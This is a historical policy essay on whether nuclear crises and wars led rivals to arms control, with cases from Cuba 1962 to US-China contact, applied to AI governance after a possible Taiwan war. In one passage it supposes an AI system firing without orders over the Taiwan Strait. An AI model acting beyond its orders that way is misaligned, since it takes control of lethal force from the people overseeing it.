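### What else changed between 1961 and 1963

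The Cuban crisis could have changed Khrushchev's mind about a limited ban, but so could the many tests both sides had carried out in the meantime. The four nuclear powers set off 178 explosions in 1962, a record. At the July 1962 news conference, another reporter had asked Kennedy whether an agreement might be possible once the Soviets finished their next series of tests. Kennedy complained that each side wanted to be the last to test. If Moscow became more willing to stop because it had the results it wanted, a ban might have come in 1963 or 1964 without a crisis.

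Germany gave the two governments a further reason to want a test ban. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron 2020) draws on the historian Marc Trachtenberg, who argued that Khrushchev threatened West Berlin largely because he feared West Germany would acquire nuclear weapons. Signing the test ban would make it much harder for a country to develop them. In their exchanges over the treaty, American and Soviet officials reached an unwritten understanding that West Germany would have less reason to want a bomb if Moscow left West Berlin alone, and that it would have to forgo one if it wanted the city to be safe.

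The missile crisis still matters in Cameron's account. Kennedy could take up the German question only afterwards, because Khrushchev had concluded from his failure in Cuba that confrontation no longer worked. On this reading, Khrushchev did learn from the crisis, but he could have learned the same lesson from a diplomatic defeat that brought nobody close to nuclear war.

Both governments were also thinking about other countries. Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, described a Chinese bomb as the greatest single threat to the status quo in the years ahead, and Kennedy hoped the test ban treaty would slow the spread of nuclear weapons. The treaty did not stop China, which exploded its first bomb in October 1964 and kept testing above ground until 1980.

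These causes could all have operated together, and historians cannot separate their effects. The crisis most likely hastened the 1963 treaty, since its terms and public support already existed by September 1962. It did not resolve the two governments' dispute over inspections, and they did not agree to ban underground tests until 1996.

### Beliefs that came before the crisis

Sarah Bidgood, a researcher at the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation (IGCC), has used archives to test whether Cold War nuclear crises drove leaders to arms control by teaching them how dangerous the weapons were, as is usually said of Cuba. She examined what leaders believed before they took office, how far those beliefs changed, and which policies they pursued after a crisis.

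*Five Questions on What History Can Teach Us About Today's Nuclear World* (Bidgood 2025), an interview, reports that arms control followed some crises and not others. Where it did, the leaders had valued arms control beforehand. Kennedy had supported it long before October 1962, and the crisis gave him a "window of opportunity" to pursue it. A president who thought that stronger forces were the best protection against nuclear war might respond to the same scare with a build-up. The abstract of an earlier talk, *Do Nuclear Crises Lead to Arms Control?* (Bidgood 2024), concludes that electing leaders who already value arms control is more likely to restart negotiations than relying on a crisis to convince leaders of its value.

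Bidgood developed this work in a doctoral dissertation at King's College London. Her IGCC profile, *Sarah Bidgood*, lists a book and a series of articles among her plans, but she has not yet published the full study. The interview and the abstract include her conclusions and the example of Kennedy but not the names of the other crises she compared, so it is hard to tell how many cases support the general finding or how she treated leaders with mixed beliefs.

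Her finding weakens the catalyst thesis less than it may seem to, because the thesis does not depend on leaders learning from a crisis. Even if Kennedy learned nothing in October 1962, the crisis would still have opened a post-crisis window if it gave him the political room to do what he had wanted to do since 1961, much as Kingdon's theory would predict. According to its abstract, *Why Leaders Pursue Arms Control*, another talk by Bidgood, presents a theory of how leaders' beliefs and outside events combine in this way. If she is right, though, a scare cannot be expected to convert leaders who do not want an agreement.

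For AI, this means that the beliefs of whoever governs in Washington and Beijing at the time of a war would matter a great deal. Trump's and Xi's public statements at Shenzhen are a poor guide to those beliefs. Bidgood warns against confident claims about what either man believes about nuclear risk, because the archives that would show it are closed and the Chinese ones may never open. Their views on AI are probably no better known.

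### The evidence that leaders learned

The American political scientist Graham Allison gives experience a larger role. In *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, which has the same title as Morgan's article, Allison (2022) relates that Kennedy privately put the chance of nuclear war during the crisis at between one in three and even. In his American University speech, Kennedy warned nuclear powers against confrontations that force an opponent to choose between humiliation and nuclear war. Allison considers this the central lesson Kennedy drew from Cuba. He sees the halt to atmospheric tests as a way of applying that lesson, reasoning that a country that wants its rival to hold back must first hold back itself.

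The speech is good evidence of what Kennedy thought in June 1963, but weaker evidence of what he learned from the crisis, since he had already offered to give up atmospheric tests in 1961. Other people and events may also have influenced the timing. Bidgood, too, credits the halt with breaking the deadlock, but Khrushchev had agreed to receive the envoys before Kennedy announced the halt.

Khrushchev is a better candidate for learning through fear, and Cohen counts him as one of his main examples. Morgan describes what Khrushchev faced on 27 October: Soviet officers in Cuba had shot down a U-2 against his orders, and Fidel Castro, convinced that an American invasion was coming, had dictated a letter urging him to launch a full nuclear strike if it did. Khrushchev later told his ambassador in Havana that the letter had influenced his decision to accept Kennedy's conditions. Fear evidently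 helped to end the crisis. It is less clear whether it still influenced him the following July, after months in which he had offered inspections, haggled over their number and withdrawn the offer.

Kennedy and Khrushchev did not stay in office long after the crisis. Kennedy was assassinated in November 1963, and Khrushchev's colleagues removed him eleven months later. Buchleiter writes that they did so partly because he seemed to have given in to Kennedy over Cuba. If leaders learn this kind of caution only from personal experience, as Cohen argues, the two governments lost much of it when these men left office.

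### Mistrust and more missiles

The crisis also made some kinds of cooperation harder. Bidgood (2022), in *A New Nuclear Arms Race Is a Real Possibility*, quotes Kennedy telling Khrushchev in November 1962 that the discovery of the missiles had been "a deep and dangerous shock". She argues that the resulting mistrust made progress on arms control almost impossible for eight months. Her claim fits the test ban but not the hotline, which Moscow accepted in the sixth month. Mistrust did more harm to the test ban talks, which involved the question of inspectors on Soviet soil, than to the hotline talks.

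Some Americans concluded that military strength had decided the crisis. Kennedy told the West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, in November 1962 that the United States had got its way because it had superior forces, and that the West should strengthen them further. His defense secretary, Robert McNamara, argued to the Senate that the test ban could increase American superiority, because the United States was better at underground testing. Some of this was meant to win over a nervous ally and doubtful senators. Cameron notes that by the time the treaty was signed, Kennedy realized that even an American first strike could not meaningfully limit Soviet retaliation. But some analysts still cite Cuba as proof that a nuclear advantage gives a country leverage, a claim that the Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) sets out to refute.

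The Soviet Union built long-range missiles until its force approached the American one in the late 1960s. The humiliation in Cuba probably strengthened the case for missiles that Moscow was going to build anyway, much as it strengthened the case for the test ban. Khrushchev had reorganised his missile programme before the crisis, and Macmillan's *The Arms Race and the Nuclear Brink*, a history textbook, links the Soviet build-up to Kennedy's fivefold increase in long-range missiles.

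### Near misses that leaders knew of, and those they did not

A near miss can change a leader's mind only if the leader hears about it. Several of the most alarming events of October 1962 stayed hidden from Washington for decades. The table draws on Morgan's account.

| Event | What Washington knew in 1963 | What Moscow knew in 1963 |
|---|---|---|
| An American U-2 strays into Soviet airspace | The whole incident | The whole incident |
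| A Soviet crew shoots down a U-2 over Cuba against Khrushchev's orders | The shootdown, but not the disobedience | The whole incident |
| Castro urges a nuclear strike if the United States invades | Nothing | Khrushchev had the letter |
| The Soviet Union sends about 100 short-range nuclear weapons to Cuba | Nothing | Khrushchev had ordered it |
| Soviet troops place nuclear cruise missiles near the American base at Guantánamo | Nothing | Commanders in Cuba knew |
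| The captain of the submarine B-59 threatens to fire a nuclear torpedo | The submarine's presence, but not the threat | Officers on board knew |

The plane that strayed into Siberia was sampling the air for traces of Soviet nuclear tests, a method that would soon help each side check compliance with the test ban. Khrushchev protested to Kennedy the next day that Soviet forces could have taken the plane for a bomber. Both leaders knew the incident could have led to war, so it could have influenced them in 1963.

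The two sides could not have drawn the same lesson from the shootdown over Cuba. Khrushchev knew that his officers had disobeyed him, while Kennedy's advisers could not understand why Moscow would destroy an American plane while offering a deal. If an AI system fired without orders over the Taiwan Strait, Beijing and Washington could also draw different lessons from it.

Many accounts of how close the world came to nuclear war now include the story of the submarine B-59. American ships dropped practice depth charges to make it surface. When its captain, Valentin Savitsky, came up, he saw searchlights and a plane firing warning shots, and shouted that he was going below to launch his nuclear torpedo. An officer carrying signalling equipment briefly blocked the ladder, which gave another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, time to persuade Savitsky that the Americans were only signalling. According to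 Morgan, recent research suggests that B-59 was not quite as close to firing as historians used to think.

Neither Kennedy nor the senators who approved the test ban knew about Savitsky's threat or the short-range warheads. A Soviet general disclosed the warheads at a conference in Havana in 1992, where McNamara was stunned to hear of them. The threat and the warheads are good evidence of how dangerous the crisis was, but they cannot help explain why Washington signed anything in 1963.

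### A crisis without a battle

Soviet forces killed one American in the crisis, Major Rudolf Anderson, when they shot down his U-2 over Cuba. Kennedy had said beforehand that he would attack any missile battery that shot down a U-2, but he chose not to. Neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev had to explain thousands of deaths to the public before negotiating with the other.

That could easily have been different. If Khrushchev had refused the deal, Kennedy intended to order air strikes and an invasion, and he had told the military to be ready on 29 or 30 October. The cruise missiles near Guantánamo carried warheads about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, and some 5,000 Americans were at the base. Morgan judges that Soviet troops would probably have used nuclear weapons against an invasion and that the United States would probably have responded with its own. The survivors would have had far more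 reason to fear another war, but they would also have had an enemy to blame for the one they had just been through. They might well have wanted a hotline, but it is much less clear that Khrushchev would have received Harriman in Moscow the following July.

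## Other wars and nuclear scares between rivals

The Cuban missile crisis ended without a battle, and the two governments had unfinished proposals to return to. Other crises between rivals went differently, so comparing them can suggest which conditions matter for reaching an agreement. The useful points of comparison are whether the rivals fought each other, who won, whether their leaders stayed in office, whether anyone had prepared an agreement beforehand, what the two sides agreed to, and how long it took.

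### The October 1973 war

On 6 October 1973, Egypt and Syria attacked Israeli forces in Sinai and on the Golan Heights, which Israel had occupied since 1967. Egyptian troops crossed the Suez Canal, and Israeli troops then crossed it the other way and cut off an Egyptian army. More than 2,000 Israelis and many more Egyptians and Syrians died in about three weeks. Yet Egypt and Israel signed an agreement less than three months after the ceasefire.

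The first disengagement agreement between Egypt and Israel grew out of talks between their officers at Kilometre 101 on the Cairo–Suez road, according to the Center for Israel Education. The American secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, then flew back and forth between the governments and finished the deal in eight days, according to ADST (2016), an American association that records diplomats' memories. Israel withdrew from the western bank of the Suez Canal, and Egypt reduced its forces on the eastern bank. In a second agreement in September 1975, Israel gave up two mountain passes and an oil field in Sinai, and the United Nations monitored a buffer zone between the armies. A peace treaty followed in 1979.

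The war very probably caused these agreements. In February 1971 the Egyptian president, Anwar Sadat, had proposed a partial Israeli withdrawal that would let the canal reopen, but nothing came of it. The Office of the Historian's *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War* says the war made the Nixon administration see that Arab frustration over the occupied territories could have major strategic consequences. Of the cases considered here, this is the best evidence that fighting can produce an agreement where peacetime diplomacy was failing.

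But conditions in 1973 were unusually favourable. The two armies were so entangled that neither could safely stay where it was. Sadat could present the canal crossing as a victory, and Israel had ended the war with the military advantage. Both sides also wanted something from Washington, which could put pressure on them. The Center for Israel Education notes that President Ford suspended arms deliveries to Israel in 1975 when it hesitated over a Sinai agreement. American civilians then staffed watch stations near the Sinai passes, so neither side had to rely on enemy inspectors.

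No country has that kind of influence over both the United States and China. The Sinai agreements also dealt with where the armies were positioned, which was the immediate danger. After a Taiwan war, the closest AI equivalent would be a ceasefire term, such as one keeping autonomous drones out of a strip of the strait. A limit on training AI models in Virginia or Inner Mongolia would have much less to do with stopping the fighting.

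### Agreements already under way

In the spring of 1972 the United States was bombing North Vietnam, a Soviet ally. On 9 May it laid mines off Haiphong, the port where Soviet ships unloaded supplies. President Nixon was due in Moscow two weeks later, and the Office of the Historian titles its documents on this period "Summit in the Balance". The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, received him anyway. On 25 May, with the mines still in place, the two countries' navies signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which set rules to stop their warships and aircraft from colliding with or harassing one another.

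Work on the agreement had begun long before. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the United States proposed talks in March 1968, after a series of close passes and bumps between ships, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970. The historian David Winkler, cited by the U.S. Naval Institute, says such incidents had become more common because the Soviet naval build-up after the Cuban crisis and American involvement in Vietnam brought the two fleets closer together. The Vietnam War thus added to the danger that the agreement addressed, but the mining of Haiphong did not help bring the agreement about.

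The talks took only two sessions of nine days each. Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, attributes the speed to the naval staffs, who treated the matter as a practical one and kept it away from political attention. The agreement outlived the Soviet Union, and American and Russian delegations toasted its fortieth anniversary in Washington (Winkler 2022, *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*). Technical officials working on the AI incident channel might similarly be able to continue through a standoff over Taiwan. But the American and Soviet navies never fought a battle, and officials would find it harder to continue after one.

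India and Pakistan seem at first to fit the catalyst thesis better. In the winter of 1986–87 India held a huge military exercise, Brasstacks, in the desert near the Pakistani border. Pakistan moved its own forces, and each government suspected the other of preparing to attack. In an interview published by ADST (2017), Grant Smith, an American diplomat responsible for India at the time, recalled that India was wrong about where a Pakistani division was. The two governments agreed to pull back troops in February 1987. On 31 December 1988 they signed a pact not to attack each other's nuclear sites.

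But *Assessing the Efficacy of the India-Pakistan Agreement on Prohibition of Attack* (Mehmood, 2024) traces the pact to the years after Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. Pakistan received intelligence reports that India might bomb Pakistan's uranium enrichment plant. In 1983 Pakistan's chief nuclear scientist warned his Indian counterpart that Pakistan would respond by striking nuclear facilities in Mumbai. In December 1985, about a year before Brasstacks, the Indian prime minister, Rajiv Gandhi, and the Pakistani president, Zia-ul-Haq, publicly promised not to attack each other's nuclear facilities.

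Negotiators then settled most of a common draft in their first two rounds of talks. Mehmood cites an Indian press conference of 28 December 1986 for this, before the Brasstacks exercise became a crisis. The third round did not take place until June 1988, so Brasstacks may even have slowed the work. The earlier fear of an air raid, which neither country carried out, did help produce the pact.

The remaining dispute was about inspection. Pakistan wanted a clause on regular contacts to implement the pact, but eventually dropped it because India suspected that Pakistan would use it to introduce mutual inspections. Instead, each country gives the other the coordinates of its nuclear sites every January. The Stanley Center's *Through the Sands of Time* (2024) describes the lists as covering "at least a set" of the facilities, wording that allows for omissions. The exchange has continued even during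 crises. Some critics call it merely symbolic, but Mehmood replies that it opened the way to other agreements.

One of those agreements is more likely to have resulted from Brasstacks. In April 1991 India and Pakistan agreed to give each other advance notice of military exercises near their border, and the lack of such notice had been the problem in 1986–87. But the agreement came four years later, and a new confrontation over Kashmir in 1990 had given them a more recent reason for it.

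The next large mobilisation began after gunmen attacked India's parliament in December 2001. Hundreds of thousands of Indian and Pakistani troops faced each other for about ten months. In October 2005 the two countries agreed to give each other at least 72 hours' notice of ballistic missile tests. Arms Control Today's *India, Pakistan Sign Missile Notification Pact* reports that the agreement also requires test missiles to stay at least 40 kilometres from the border in flight and to land at least 70 kilometres from it. The pact does not cover cruise missiles, which Pakistan had first tested that August.

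India and Pakistan had first promised such notices in a memorandum of February 1999, which is cited in the opening of the pact (text published by the Stimson Center). Within three months they were fighting in the Kargil district of Kashmir. They signed the pact more than six years after the promise, following that small war and the standoff. If Musharraf learned from the fear of 2002, as Cohen argues, that may explain why Pakistan became more willing to negotiate. But the idea came before the standoff, and the fighting in 1999 may well have delayed the pact by several years.

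### Wars and scares followed by hostility

The Soviet Union and China had a direct telephone line between their leaders when their troops fought over an island in the Ussuri River in March 1969. On 21 March, Kosygin used it to try to reach Mao. The Chinese operator called him a "revisionist element" and hung up. According to Wilson Center's *Telegram to East German Foreign Ministry from Ambassador to China* (1969), the Chinese foreign ministry said the next day that, given the state of relations, a direct line was "no longer advantageous". It asked Moscow to use diplomatic channels.

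The operator was not following a considered policy. Premier Zhou Enlai was shocked to hear how the operator had treated Kosygin, and Mao ordered preparations for negotiations. But Zhou also advised against telephone contact, because China had received reports of Soviet troop movements. An AI incident channel could fail in the same way after a clash over Taiwan if officials thought answering a call would look weak or distract them from an incoming attack.

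Kosygin and Zhou did not meet until 11 September, at Beijing airport. By then there had been another deadly clash in Xinjiang, and Soviet officials had hinted at strikes on Chinese nuclear sites. Border talks began in October and the clashes stopped, which gives the catalyst thesis some support. But the two sides had provisionally agreed on most of the eastern border in 1964, and they did not sign a treaty on it until 1991.

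The Vietnam War kept the United States and Vietnam apart for two decades after it ended. American troops left in 1973, and after North Vietnam won in 1975, Washington extended its trade embargo to the whole country. Talks on diplomatic relations in 1977 and 1978 failed, first because Hanoi demanded reconstruction aid that Nixon had promised, and then because of its growing ties with Moscow and its conflict with Cambodia. The two governments worked together to find missing American servicemen before the United States lifted the embargo in 1994 and opened diplomatic relations in July 1995. This case is weaker evidence for the rival thesis than the dates suggest, since neither country needed the other's cooperation to avert a disaster of the kind that nuclear weapons or AI might cause.

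Russia's war in Ukraine is a more direct test of the thesis. In March 2022, Bidgood asked whether coming close to nuclear war would lead Washington and Moscow to negotiate again or to start a new arms race. The scare came that autumn, when President Putin hinted at using nuclear weapons as Russian troops retreated. In October, Biden said that the risk of nuclear "Armageddon" was the highest since the Cuban missile crisis.

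The main surviving arms control agreement between the United States and Russia was New START, a 2010 treaty that limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and allowed on-site inspections. The two sides paused inspections during the Covid pandemic. In November 2022 Russia called off a meeting in Cairo about resuming them, and on 21 February 2023 Putin suspended Russian participation in the treaty. He complained that the Americans wanted to visit Russian bases while the West was helping Ukraine to attack them. Ukrainian drones had struck a bomber base at Engels in December. Putin may have had other motives, but his complaint fits the danger in Coe and Vaynman's model, that inspections can make a country's forces more vulnerable to attack.

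Less demanding arrangements survived. Russia promised to keep notifying the United States of missile launches under a 1988 agreement. The American and Russian militaries had also opened a line to prevent accidental clashes a week after the invasion of Ukraine.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. The treaty allowed only one extension, which the two countries had already used, so the war in Ukraine did not cause the expiry. It did more to hinder a successor treaty. American and Russian officials had begun talks on strategic stability in 2021, and Washington broke them off after the invasion. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the old limits for another year if the United States did too, but the two governments had not signed an agreement to do so when the treaty ended.

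The continuing war could by itself explain much of why this scare did so little for arms control. The two sides also shared the fear less equally than in 1962. Khrushchev knew he had lost control of officers in Cuba, whereas Putin was using nuclear threats to discourage Western help for Ukraine. If Putin believed the threats worked, he learned that nuclear weapons are useful.

India and Pakistan fought again in May 2025. After gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir, India bombed sites in Pakistan on 7 May, and the two exchanged air, missile and drone strikes until a ceasefire on 10 May. Each government told its public that it had won. The Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, said that India would no longer tolerate nuclear blackmail. Pakistan promoted its army chief to field marshal and announced a new rocket force that August. After the ceasefire, India kept a treaty on sharing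 the waters of the Indus suspended.

The oldest and simplest arrangements worked here too. The two military operations chiefs settled the ceasefire over their hotline, and the governments exchanged their lists of nuclear sites again on 1 January 2026. A short clash over Taiwan could end similarly, with both sides still using their prewar arrangements and neither interested in new ones.

### Did Able Archer change Reagan?

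In November 1983 NATO commanders rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83, and some Soviet forces went on alert. Many accounts hold that Moscow thought the exercise was cover for a real attack, and that learning of this fear turned President Reagan from confrontation to diplomacy. If so, a near miss changed US policy without any fighting.

The first half of the story is disputed and comes largely from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who was spying for Britain. The historian Simon Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, looked for signs of alarm in the archives of Soviet allies and the recollections of Soviet officials and found hardly any. The Politburo, the Soviet leadership's main decision-making body, discussed only domestic matters at its first meeting after the exercise. The alert ended on 9 November, the day the exercise's imaginary war turned nuclear.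 But an American intelligence review in 1990 found "little doubt" that the Soviets were genuinely worried, according to a passage published by the National Security Archive, a research group that obtains declassified records. The review relied on Western sources, but many Soviet military records remain closed, so Miles's case is strong for the Politburo and weaker for field commanders.

The catalyst thesis, however, depends on what Reagan believed. His national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, recalled in 2009 that the Soviet reaction had been on the president's mind during a trip to Asia from 8 to 14 November 1983. The National Security Archive pairs this recollection with Reagan's diary. On 16 November he wrote about opening a direct channel to the Soviets outside the bureaucracy. Two days later he described them as "so paranoid about being attacked" that the United States ought to tell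 them it had no such intention. On 19 November, according to the Office of the Historian, his advisers discussed the need for a speech, and he gave a conciliatory one on 16 January 1984.

The turn had started before Able Archer, although the sequence is suggestive. The Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988, Volume IV, Soviet Union* dates Secretary of State George Shultz's four-part agenda for talks with Moscow to the first months of 1983. In March, in the same speech that called the Soviet Union an evil empire, Reagan called for the eventual elimination of nuclear weapons. On 10 October, a month before the exercise, he noted that *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, had left him greatly depressed. McFarlane was recalling events from 26 years earlier, and the diary entries do not mention Able Archer.

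The exercise may have made Reagan's worry more urgent, but it probably did not create it. His change of tone also did not bring quick results. The Soviet Union walked out of talks on intermediate-range missiles in late November 1983, when new American missiles arrived in Europe, and the two sides did not sign a treaty on intermediate-range missiles until Gorbachev had been in power for more than two years. They agreed in July 1984 to add a fax link to the hotline, but Reagan's government had already proposed that in May 1983.

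The downing of a South Korean airliner that autumn had a clearer effect on Soviet leaders. A Soviet fighter shot it down on 1 September, killing all 269 people on board. Miles reports that on 24 November the Politburo decided not to shoot down the next foreign aircraft that strayed into Soviet airspace. This change of policy required no agreement with Washington.

### What separates the two groups

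The table leaves out smaller arrangements, such as the hotlines that remained in use. Delays run from the end of the war or the height of the crisis, unless the table gives another starting point.

| Crisis | Direct combat | Winner | Leaders afterwards | Earlier work on an agreement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt–Israel, 1973 | Three weeks | Israel ahead, but both claimed success | Sadat stayed; Golda Meir resigned in 1974 | An idea from 1971 | Withdrawals in 3 months, more in 23 |
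| India–Pakistan, 1986–87 | None | Nobody | Gandhi stayed; Zia died in 1988 | Promise of 1985 and most of a draft | Pact on nuclear sites in about 2 years |
| India–Pakistan, 2001–02 | Border shelling | Nobody | Musharraf stayed; India changed government in 2004 | Promise of 1999 | Missile-test notices in 3 years |
| US–Soviet Union, 1972 | None; the US fought a Soviet ally | Undecided | Both stayed | First round of talks complete | Naval rules 16 days after the mining |
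| China–Soviet Union, 1969 | Short clashes | Nobody | Both stayed | Partial border draft of 1964 | Talks in 7 months, border treaty in 22 years |
| US–Vietnam, to 1975 | Years | North Vietnam | Nixon resigned in 1974 | None | Diplomatic relations after 20 years |
| US–Russia over Ukraine, 2022 | None; the US armed Ukraine | Undecided | Putin stayed; Biden left in 2025 | No draft to succeed New START | Treaty suspended, then expired |
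| India–Pakistan, 2025 | Four days | Both claimed victory | Both stayed | None | Ceasefire, with the water treaty still suspended |
| US–Soviet Union, 1983 (disputed) | None | Nobody | Reagan stayed; Andropov died in 1984 | Hotline proposal of May 1983 | Better hotline in 8 months, missile treaty in 4 years |

Direct combat does not predict agreement as neatly as the rival thesis would suggest. Egypt and Israel reached an agreement within months of a bloody war, while Washington and Moscow lost a treaty without fighting each other. Leaders' job security also seems to matter little. Pakistan signed the 1988 pact four weeks after Benazir Bhutto became prime minister, which fits Vaynman's argument about upheaval, but Nixon and Brezhnev were both secure in office when they signed agreements in 1972.

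A clear defeat looks like a bad sign for later agreement, though Vietnam is the only example. In the four crises that led to agreement, neither side had won so completely that it could ignore what the other wanted. The same is true of three of the four cases that led to hostility, so a draw is not enough to bring agreement.

Preparation may better explain why some crises were followed by agreement and others by hostility. Leaving aside Able Archer, negotiators had already done much of the work in three of the four crises followed by agreement, compared with one of the four followed by hostility, as Kingdon's theory would predict. But if preparation made no difference, a gap at least this large in this direction would still appear in 17 of the 70 ways of distributing four prepared cases among eight, or about 24 percent of the time. Even this calculation makes the evidence look stronger than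 it is, because the cases weren't chosen at random and three of the eight involve the same two countries.

The governments that reached agreement also tended to want something else from each other or from Washington. Brezhnev wanted his summit, and Sadat wanted American help to recover Sinai. The Reagan administration encouraged the Indian–Pakistani pact because it hoped the two countries would cooperate against the Soviet occupation of Afghanistan. This may be the most important difference, but it is also the easiest to imagine in hindsight, because a historian who knows that two governments signed a pact can usually find reasons why they wanted better relations.

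Classifying the cases differently would also change the picture. The Sino-Soviet clashes could count as support for the catalyst thesis, since the shooting stopped and talks began, and the 2001–02 standoff could count against it if the 2005 pact only fulfilled a 1999 promise that conflict had delayed. None of the cases shows what the same governments would have done in peacetime. Even a few cases can disprove a rule, though. The Sinai agreements show that a war with thousands of deaths doesn't have to rule out early, monitored agreement between the enemies, and the loss of New START shows that a nuclear scare doesn't reliably lead rivals to negotiate.

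## What the Korean War and later crises did to US–China contact

The United States and China have gone to war with each other once, in Korea. Since 1995 they have also had several smaller crises, and after most of them one government stopped talking to the other for months.

### Korea and the two decades after it

Chinese troops entered the Korean War in October 1950, as American-led forces approached the Chinese border. About 36,600 Americans had died by the armistice of July 1953. The Chinese government counts about 198,000 Chinese dead, and some Western estimates are twice as high. The United States banned trade with China in December 1950, and President Nixon did not lift the embargo until June 1971. The two countries opened full diplomatic relations on 1 January 1979, more than 25 years after the armistice. For much of that time, their only regular contact was talks between ambassadors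 in Geneva and Warsaw.

The war also tied the United States to Taiwan. According to Goldstein (2025) in *Target Taiwan*, written for a think tank that favours a smaller American military role abroad, President Truman said in January 1950 that Taiwan was part of China and had apparently decided not to defend it against a Communist invasion. He reversed himself that June, when North Korea attacked the South, and sent the Seventh Fleet into the Taiwan Strait. The fleet was meant to stop Mao from invading Taiwan and to stop Chiang Kai-shek, the Nationalist leader who had fled there, from attacking the mainland, according to Stares and Sacks in *The Next Taiwan Crisis Won't Be Like the Last*. Beijing saw this as American intervention in a civil war that the Communists had almost won.

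Alliances then made the dispute harder to settle. China had signed a treaty with the Soviet Union in February 1950. The United States signed one with Taiwan in 1954, during the first of two crises over small islands that Chiang's forces held near the Chinese coast. It also kept nuclear weapons on Taiwan from the late 1950s until 1974. Domestic politics gave leaders little reason to compromise. Republicans accused Truman of losing China to communism, and for years most American politicians avoided calling for recognition of the communist government. In 1958, as his forces shelled the offshore islands, Mao told colleagues that tension with the United States helped him mobilise the population for the Great Leap Forward, his campaign of forced industrialisation.

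The Korean War made Washington somewhat more cautious. President Johnson refused to invade North Vietnam partly because he feared that China would send in troops again. But a government can show this kind of restraint without signing an agreement. Washington's caution was also limited, since both Kennedy and Johnson considered using Taiwan's forces against China's nuclear programme.

A shared enemy, the Soviet Union, did more than the memory of the Korean War to end the estrangement between the United States and China. After the Sino-Soviet border clashes of 1969, China wanted US reassurance so that it could concentrate on the Soviet threat, and Nixon wanted help in getting out of Vietnam. In November 1969 the US Navy quietly ended its patrol of the Taiwan Strait. Three months later American diplomats told the Chinese that Washington intended to reduce its forces on Taiwan as tensions in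 the area fell. Henry Kissinger, then Nixon's national security adviser, flew secretly to Beijing in July 1971, and Nixon followed in February 1972. The dispute over Taiwan still delayed full relations for almost seven more years, until Washington broke off diplomatic relations with Taipei and gave notice that it would end their defence treaty.

The two countries might have been enemies in the 1950s even without the Korean War, since Mao had already sided with Moscow. But the war almost certainly made the hostility last longer, because it led Truman's successors to promise to protect Taiwan, which he had been ready to give up.

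After a war over Taiwan, no third country would be likely to push the United States and China together as the Soviet Union did in 1971. Some people expect AI itself to do so. Mark Beall, the Pentagon's first director of AI strategy and now head of an advocacy group, argues in *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (Townhall, 2026) that a mutual threat can support coordination even without trust. But in 1971 each government could see for itself the Soviet divisions on China's border. A dangerous AI system would probably come from an American or a Chinese laboratory, and after a war each government might treat the other's laboratories as the threat.

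### The Taiwan Strait, 1995–96

In 1995 Washington let Taiwan's president, Lee Teng-hui, visit Cornell University, where he had studied. The commander of China's air force, who was touring the United States, went home five days early in protest. Beijing recalled its ambassador for about four months and suspended talks on missile exports. That July the Chinese military fired ballistic missiles into the East China Sea. In March 1996, shortly before Taiwan's first democratic presidential election, it fired four more into waters near the island's two main ports, and President Clinton sent two aircraft carriers to the area.

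Yet the two militaries kept meeting. The fullest record of their contacts in this period is Kan (2014), *U.S.-China Military Contacts*, a Congressional Research Service report. It shows that a Pentagon health official visited China during the missile firings and signed a memorandum on medical exchanges.

In December 1996 the Pentagon gave the visiting Chinese defence minister a draft agreement on safety at sea, and the two governments signed one in January 1998. The crisis probably encouraged it. Recalling 1996, Admiral Joseph Prueher, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, later told a Chinese naval officer, "I remember wishing I had your telephone number." But Clinton and the Chinese president, Jiang Zemin, were also exchanging state visits in 1997 and 1998 and wanted results to announce. The agreement arranged regular meetings about safety but contained no rules for ships and aircraft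 and no procedure for talking during a crisis.

### Two fatal accidents

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's war over Kosovo, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese citizens. Clinton apologised and said that planners had mistaken the building for a Yugoslav military facility. Few people in China believed this. Crowds attacked American diplomatic buildings, and the Chinese government suspended military contacts along with talks on arms control and human rights. It kept US Navy ships out of Hong Kong until September. Senior defence talks resumed in January 2000. Washington paid compensation for the casualties and the damaged embassy, but the two governments made no agreement on preventing or managing another such accident.

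On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 reconnaissance plane over the South China Sea. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew landed on Hainan island, where China held them for 11 days. Prueher, by then the American ambassador in Beijing, now had telephone numbers for the foreign ministry and the military, but in the first hours neither answered or returned his calls. The presidential hotline, which the two countries had set up in 1998, did not help either.

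This time Washington cut contact. The defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, barred visits to China by American ships and aircraft and had officials approve other exchanges one by one. In September the two militaries still held a special meeting under the 1998 agreement to discuss how to avoid another collision. But senior defence talks resumed only in December 2002, and Rumsfeld did not visit China until 2005.

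The collision may have contributed to one new arrangement, a defence hotline. The Pentagon formally proposed it in February 2004, China agreed in principle in November 2007, and officials signed the agreement in February 2008, almost seven years after the collision. The first operational call, that May, was about American relief supplies for an earthquake in Sichuan. When Chinese vessels harassed the American surveillance ship *Impeccable* in March 2009, the US defence secretary, Robert Gates, did not use the hotline.

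### The 2014 rules of behaviour

Encounters at sea and in the air continued. In December 2013 the American cruiser *Cowpens* nearly collided with a Chinese naval vessel, and in August 2014 a Chinese fighter confronted an American patrol plane over the South China Sea. Nobody died, and neither government suspended contact. In November 2014 the two governments announced two memoranda, one on notifying each other of major military activities and one on how ships and aircraft should behave when they meet.

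Xi had proposed working groups on both subjects to President Obama in June 2013, before the *Cowpens* incident, so the near collision may have added urgency but cannot explain the proposal. The negotiators also avoided the main dispute, which is China's objection to American surveillance within 200 nautical miles of its coast. The memorandum let each side keep its own view, and it repeated existing international rules without creating binding new ones. In October 2023 the Pentagon said it had recorded more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in two years, more than in the previous decade.

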